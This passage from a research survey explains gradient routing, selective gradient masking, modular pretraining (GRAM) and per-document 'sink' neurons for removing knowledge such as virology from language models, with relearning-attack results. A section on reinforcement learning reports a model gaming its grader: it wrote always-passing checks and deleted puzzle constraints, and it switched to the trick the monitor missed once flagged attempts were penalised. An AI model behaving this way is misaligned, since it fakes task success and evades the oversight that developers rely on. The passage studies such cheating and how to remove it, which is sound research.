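Absorption requires the module to be active on unlabelled data. DEMix, which Gururangan and others introduced in 2021, does not meet this requirement. It gives each subject its own MLP, called an expert, in every layer and runs only the expert that matches the label. An unlabelled story about a forest goes through the expert for ordinary stories, so that expert has to learn about forests too. In the two-weight network, w₂ would be absent on unlabelled examples, so w₁ would rise to 1. Cloud and colleagues observed this failure when they tested DEMix on the children's stories. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert lowered the model's error on forest stories.

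### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested its tolerance of labelling errors. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Three rules govern training:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | whole network | reserved weights |
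| Labelled as ordinary | reserved weights set to zero | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | whole network | all weights |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. The masks apply to weight gradients, whereas the 2024 version masked activation gradients. Masking activation gradients also changes the gradients of earlier layers, which disrupts training. It also allows some unwanted learning in the matrices that write to the residual stream.

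In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and then removed its ability in Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate an imperfect classifier. They measured leakage by comparing the result with ordinary models trained on English and various amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. After they deleted the reserved weights, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

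Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by removing all masks and measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, as expected. But it updated the other weights only slightly less than English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

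The second experiment used a real classifier with its natural errors. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared the result with a weak filter, which leaves out only biology articles, and a strict one, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

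| Test text | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Other subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative values mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they used the freed compute to train on other subjects. Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. On unrelated subjects, its loss was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. The 38% loss on neighbouring subjects is still substantial, and a developer who cared most about medicine would prefer the weak filter.

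Removal was hard to reverse in a relearning test. A model treated with RMU regained its original knowledge of biology after 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model and the strictly filtered one both took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its slightly worse general ability. A weakly filtered model that was trained less, and had the same general loss as the masked model, matched the later part of the masked model's relearning curve.

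### A core and several modules

Removing a subject from a model also denies it to people with a good reason to use it. A developer might want to give vetted virologists a model with knowledge of virology and the public one without it. Data filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aim to get all the combinations from a single run using gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

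Each MLP block in GRAM consists of a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The block's output is

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where *h* is the input, E₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. No learned router chooses among the modules. During training the choice depends on the label of the text:

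- On ordinary text, the core runs and learns. In a fixed share of batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.
- On text about a restricted subject, the core and the matching module both run. The module always learns, but the core and the other shared weights learn in only some of the batches.

To serve a user, the developer turns on the modules for the subjects that the user may access and leaves the rest off.

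The most important setting is how often the core learns from restricted text, because it determines how much the core and the modules share. In tests on stories, Roland and colleagues raised this frequency from 0% to 100%. Scores improved from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 on ordinary stories, but scores on removed topics, where lower is better, rose from 0.69 to 0.89. So features useful for other subjects moved into the core, and some of the restricted knowledge moved with them. In the main experiments, they set the frequency to 30% for stories and 50% for specialist text.

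The share of ordinary batches that include a random module also has to be moderate. When none did, the core scored 0.98 on ordinary stories by itself but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had not been trained on ordinary text. When every ordinary batch included a module, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without one.

### The compute ratio

These scores are compute ratios. Roland and colleagues train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. If L(s) is the baseline's loss after *s* steps, then L⁻¹ turns a loss back into the number of steps the baseline took to reach it. A model's compute ratio on a subject is

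L⁻¹(loss of the model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a modified model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000. The modified model's ratio is 0.6. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for every subject the developer keeps and 0 for every subject removed.

Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge of virology. If loss were proportional to s^−0.1, for example, a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only 5% higher. A useful model also cannot reach a ratio of 0, since any model that has learned English can predict many of the words in a virology paper. The ratios also differ from the compute penalties of Shilov and colleagues, who compared models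 of several sizes rather than points in one training run.

### Stories with and without aliens

For the first full test, Roland and colleagues used two million children's stories on 48 topics and gave four of the topics their own modules. The models had 26 million weights. GRAM's competitors included two methods that add or remove knowledge after the main training. FT-LoRA trains a model on ordinary text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate low-rank adapter (a compact set of additional weights) for each restricted topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a fully trained model as uncertain as possible about the text to be forgotten. The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after a short retraining on them:

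| Method | Ordinary stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models were never trained on the removed topics and still scored 0.78 on them, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. GRAM's 0.77 is therefore about as low as one could expect. In one sample, a boy wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small alien. With the module off, it continued with tiny robots working in the fields.

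Retraining almost entirely undid MaxEnt's removal. DEMix scored low on removed topics, but it did badly on everything, so the low score isn't evidence that removal worked. Its experts are all the same size and it has no shared core MLP, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories, which was small for most experts.

The separation persisted when the researchers increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text constant. Scores on retained topics stayed at about 0.9, and scores on removed topics remained between 0.65 and 0.74.

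### Four specialist subjects

Topics in children's stories are less connected than real subjects, which makes them easier to separate. Roland and colleagues therefore also trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They included general scientific papers in the ordinary text so that a module could not score well just by learning how papers look.

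GRAM and FT-LoRA nearly matched separate filtered models on ordinary text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Each used as much compute as one ordinary training run, whereas filtering needed five runs for the five combinations tested. In the few sentences the researchers examined word by word, the loss caused by switching off a module fell mostly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission".

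The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the tests in *Deep Ignorance*. It reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, but not most of GRAM's or FT-LoRA's. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the removed knowledge, as it would in a model trained on filtered data.

FT-LoRA's similar results complicate the case for GRAM. With complete labels, the decisive step seems to be keeping restricted text from changing most of the model's weights. It made little difference here whether the developer did this throughout training or added the restricted subject in a later phase. When the researchers gave GRAM low-rank adapters and FT-LoRA small MLPs, the results followed the training method, not the kind of module. They note that low-rank adapters have an advantage when there is little specialist text but may lack the capacity for more.

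GRAM's modules combined better than FT-LoRA's adapters. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four modules at once, the scores on retained subjects held steady, although the model had never trained in that configuration. FT-LoRA's scores on every subject fell when all its adapters were on. Four modules that combine freely give 16 sets of abilities from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs. The researchers don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine more reliably.

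### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM also had an advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test on a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and FT-LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, while GRAM trained the core and every module on it. With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both of the other methods. On ordinary text it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP block to 1.25%.

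They attribute the result to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. The missing labels were also spread across all kinds of restricted text, so the labelled half was representative of the rest. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kinds of document consistently, such as papers that discuss a pathogen in unfamiliar terms. Absorption would then have to extend to text unlike anything labelled, which the "California" experiment suggests it can do to some extent.

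Roland and colleagues tested seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text in proportion. They compared models that kept only virology among the four subjects. As the filtered models grew, their ratio on removed subjects fell and they became more resistant to retraining, while their scores on ordinary text and virology stayed about the same. GRAM and FT-LoRA followed the same pattern. This is probably because small models gain mostly general language skill from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific facts, which filtered models cannot get from other text.

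The trend is encouraging because many safety methods look good only in small models, but the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter results come from one run each. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was also unusually high because the researchers had changed how training combined batches at that size without adjusting another setting to match. They believe the correct score is close to the filtered model's.

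### A removable part for every article

Training a separate module for each subject works for a handful of subjects, but requests to delete data can concern any of millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) try to make each document individually removable. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP block had 500 shared neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article switched on 100 sinks, chosen pseudorandomly from the article's identity, so two articles shared only 1.25 sinks on average.

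Training does not specify which facts belong to one article. The shared neurons learn from every article, so updates from other articles keep interfering with a fact that appears only once. The article's sinks receive the same training signal with much less interference and learn the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct. This resembles absorption, except that the sinks learn the fact first because they are used less often, not because a mask blocks the other weights.

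Ghosal and colleagues tested removal by replacing an article's sinks with those of the most similar article. The model then lost most of the facts unique to the removed article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. Its scores closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Some unique facts survived, but the retrained model could predict those too, presumably by inferring them from related material. Two standard unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as unique ones. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

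This design leaves most of the weights in place. The operator only stops using one combination of sinks, so if the weights become public, the method has the same weakness as clamping a feature. Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, setting an article's sinks to zero, but with 6 million articles, about 75,000 of them share each sink. One deletion would remove about 1% of every other article's sinks, and 80 deletions would remove about 63% of the pool.

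The method also keeps any fact that appears in many sources, which is the right behavior for a copyright or privacy request. A developer worried about pathogens would want those facts removed too, and would have to group all the relevant documents into one source before training.

### Modules without labels

Labels would be unnecessary if a network could be made to divide itself along useful lines. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to achieve this by encouraging sparse connections between groups of neurons. They assigned the neurons on each side of a weight matrix to clusters and defined clusterability as

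C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If two clusters each have an internal weight of 3 and the two connections between them each have a weight of 1, then *C* is 18/20, or 0.9. An ordinary image classifier split into two clusters scored about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Golechha and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of *C* from the training loss, so that training would favour separate clusters.

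The extra training term reduced the connections between clusters. A small transformer learned a form of addition perfectly with completely separate clusters. In an image classifier, the circuits for individual classes became smaller, which should make them easier to study. But the clusters did not become more specialised. Some clusters in the image classifier were necessary for particular classes, such as trucks, but this was also true of a network trained without the extra term. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not complete an example by itself, with or without the term.

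The result makes sense because clusterability limits how much information clusters exchange but does not determine what each one computes. Two completely disconnected clusters could each do half of every task, so removing either would damage performance on all of them.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more common way to divide a network. Each layer has many experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. This design is meant to save computation, so developers usually train the router to use the experts about equally, and nothing requires an expert to correspond to a subject. Roland and colleagues cite one study in which tasks concentrated on a few experts, and another that found no reliable separation by domain. Pruning the experts used most for virology might therefore remove much of the model's knowledge of the subject or mostly harm other abilities, depending on how the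 router has learned to assign tokens.

Two papers try to improve that specialisation. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) argues that balanced use of experts is not the same as specialisation, and trains the router with information about the gradients that groups of examples produce. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), only the module in each layer that responds most strongly to an input processes it and learns from the classification error. This paper also warns that if all modules stay active during training, they can show distinct activity patterns for different classes and still depend on the rest of the layer. The same caution applies to modules that researchers identify in trained language models by their activity alone.

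Another claim is that longer training alone separates knowledge. Some networks memorise their training examples, perform poorly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly begin to generalise, a change known as grokking. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to image classifiers before and after this change. The aim was to make the models forget some of the images in two classes and keep everything else. With one method and a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the forgotten images after unlearning was 25.1% for the model from before grokking and 3.7% for the one from after it, which was also more accurate on new images. Liang and Li attribute the improvement to more modular representations, in which training on forgotten and retained images pulls the weights in less similar directions.

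The model's 3.7% accuracy on forgotten images is a questionable sign of success. A model that had never seen those images would still recognise many of them from training on other images of the same classes, so this model seems to have learned to get them wrong. Reaching the grokked state also took five to six times as much training, and Liang and Li present it as a way to study useful representations, not as practical advice.

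### Routing during reinforcement learning

Roland and colleagues did not test what happens to their modules in post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Post-training could weaken or strengthen the separation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) address a related question by applying routing during post-training.

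The researchers target reward hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a reward, including tricks that the developer did not intend. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by returning both a solution and the code that checks it, so it could cheat by writing a check that always passes or by deleting one of the puzzle's constraints. A monitor detected the first trick but not the second. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using the first trick and instead deleted the constraint in about 26% of attempts.

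Ward and colleagues left the reward unchanged and added two sets of new neurons to the frozen model. Flagged attempts updated only the "forget" set, at double strength, and all other attempts updated both sets. The model also practised separate programming problems with only the "retain" set on, so that it would work alone. With both sets on, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget set reduced cheating to nearly zero, and the model's success rate on puzzles that did not allow cheating was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without this routing of updates, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the same set was deleted.

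The unrecognised trick hardly appeared during training, presumably because the recognised one already earned the full reward, so this result is weak evidence that the forget set absorbed both. Toy tasks with a much smaller model provide better evidence. In one, adding "actually" or "indeed" to an answer earned extra reward, but the monitor detected only "actually". Ordinary training led the model to use both words often, while routing suppressed both. However, the researchers also penalised flagged answers in those tasks when only the retain set was active. In a third test, Qwen3-32B learned programming from another model's transcripts, some of which contained cheating. After the forget set was deleted, Qwen3-32B never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained only on honest transcripts.

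Routing can work in post-training, at least when the unwanted behaviour first becomes common at that stage. It is still unknown whether months of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would spread virology knowledge beyond a module built for it during pretraining.

### What a developer must know in advance

All the supervised methods require the developer to name the unwanted subject before training begins. If the developer discovers a new danger a year later, a model like GRAM has no module for it, and the developer would have to retrain the model or use the methods for ordinary models. Giving every document its own sinks postpones part of choosing the subject, but the developer must still decide what counts as one source.

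Routing does not remove the problem of overlap between abilities. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm another that depends on it, and claim only that routing may allow a better compromise. In GRAM, the more the core learns from virology papers, the better the model is at related subjects and the more virology it keeps when the module is off. A model without the module can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt, as can models trained on filtered data.

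Shilov et al. and Roland et al. judged their language models mainly by how well they predict text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills. The largest had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable systems. A modest increase in loss on virology papers might mean that a model can no longer help with a difficult experiment, or only that it is slightly worse at guessing technical terms.

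Behaviour is harder to route than knowledge, probably because it seldom comes from a small set of documents that a classifier could pick out. O'Brien and colleagues give the same reason for why behaviour is harder to filter. In reinforcement learning, a monitor can provide some of the missing labels, and a few may be enough. In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach one kind of square in a grid and avoid another. With labels on 5% of attempts, routing did as well as other methods did with six times as many. But absorption can only extend existing labels, so the method can't work on a behaviour that the monitor never recognises in any form.
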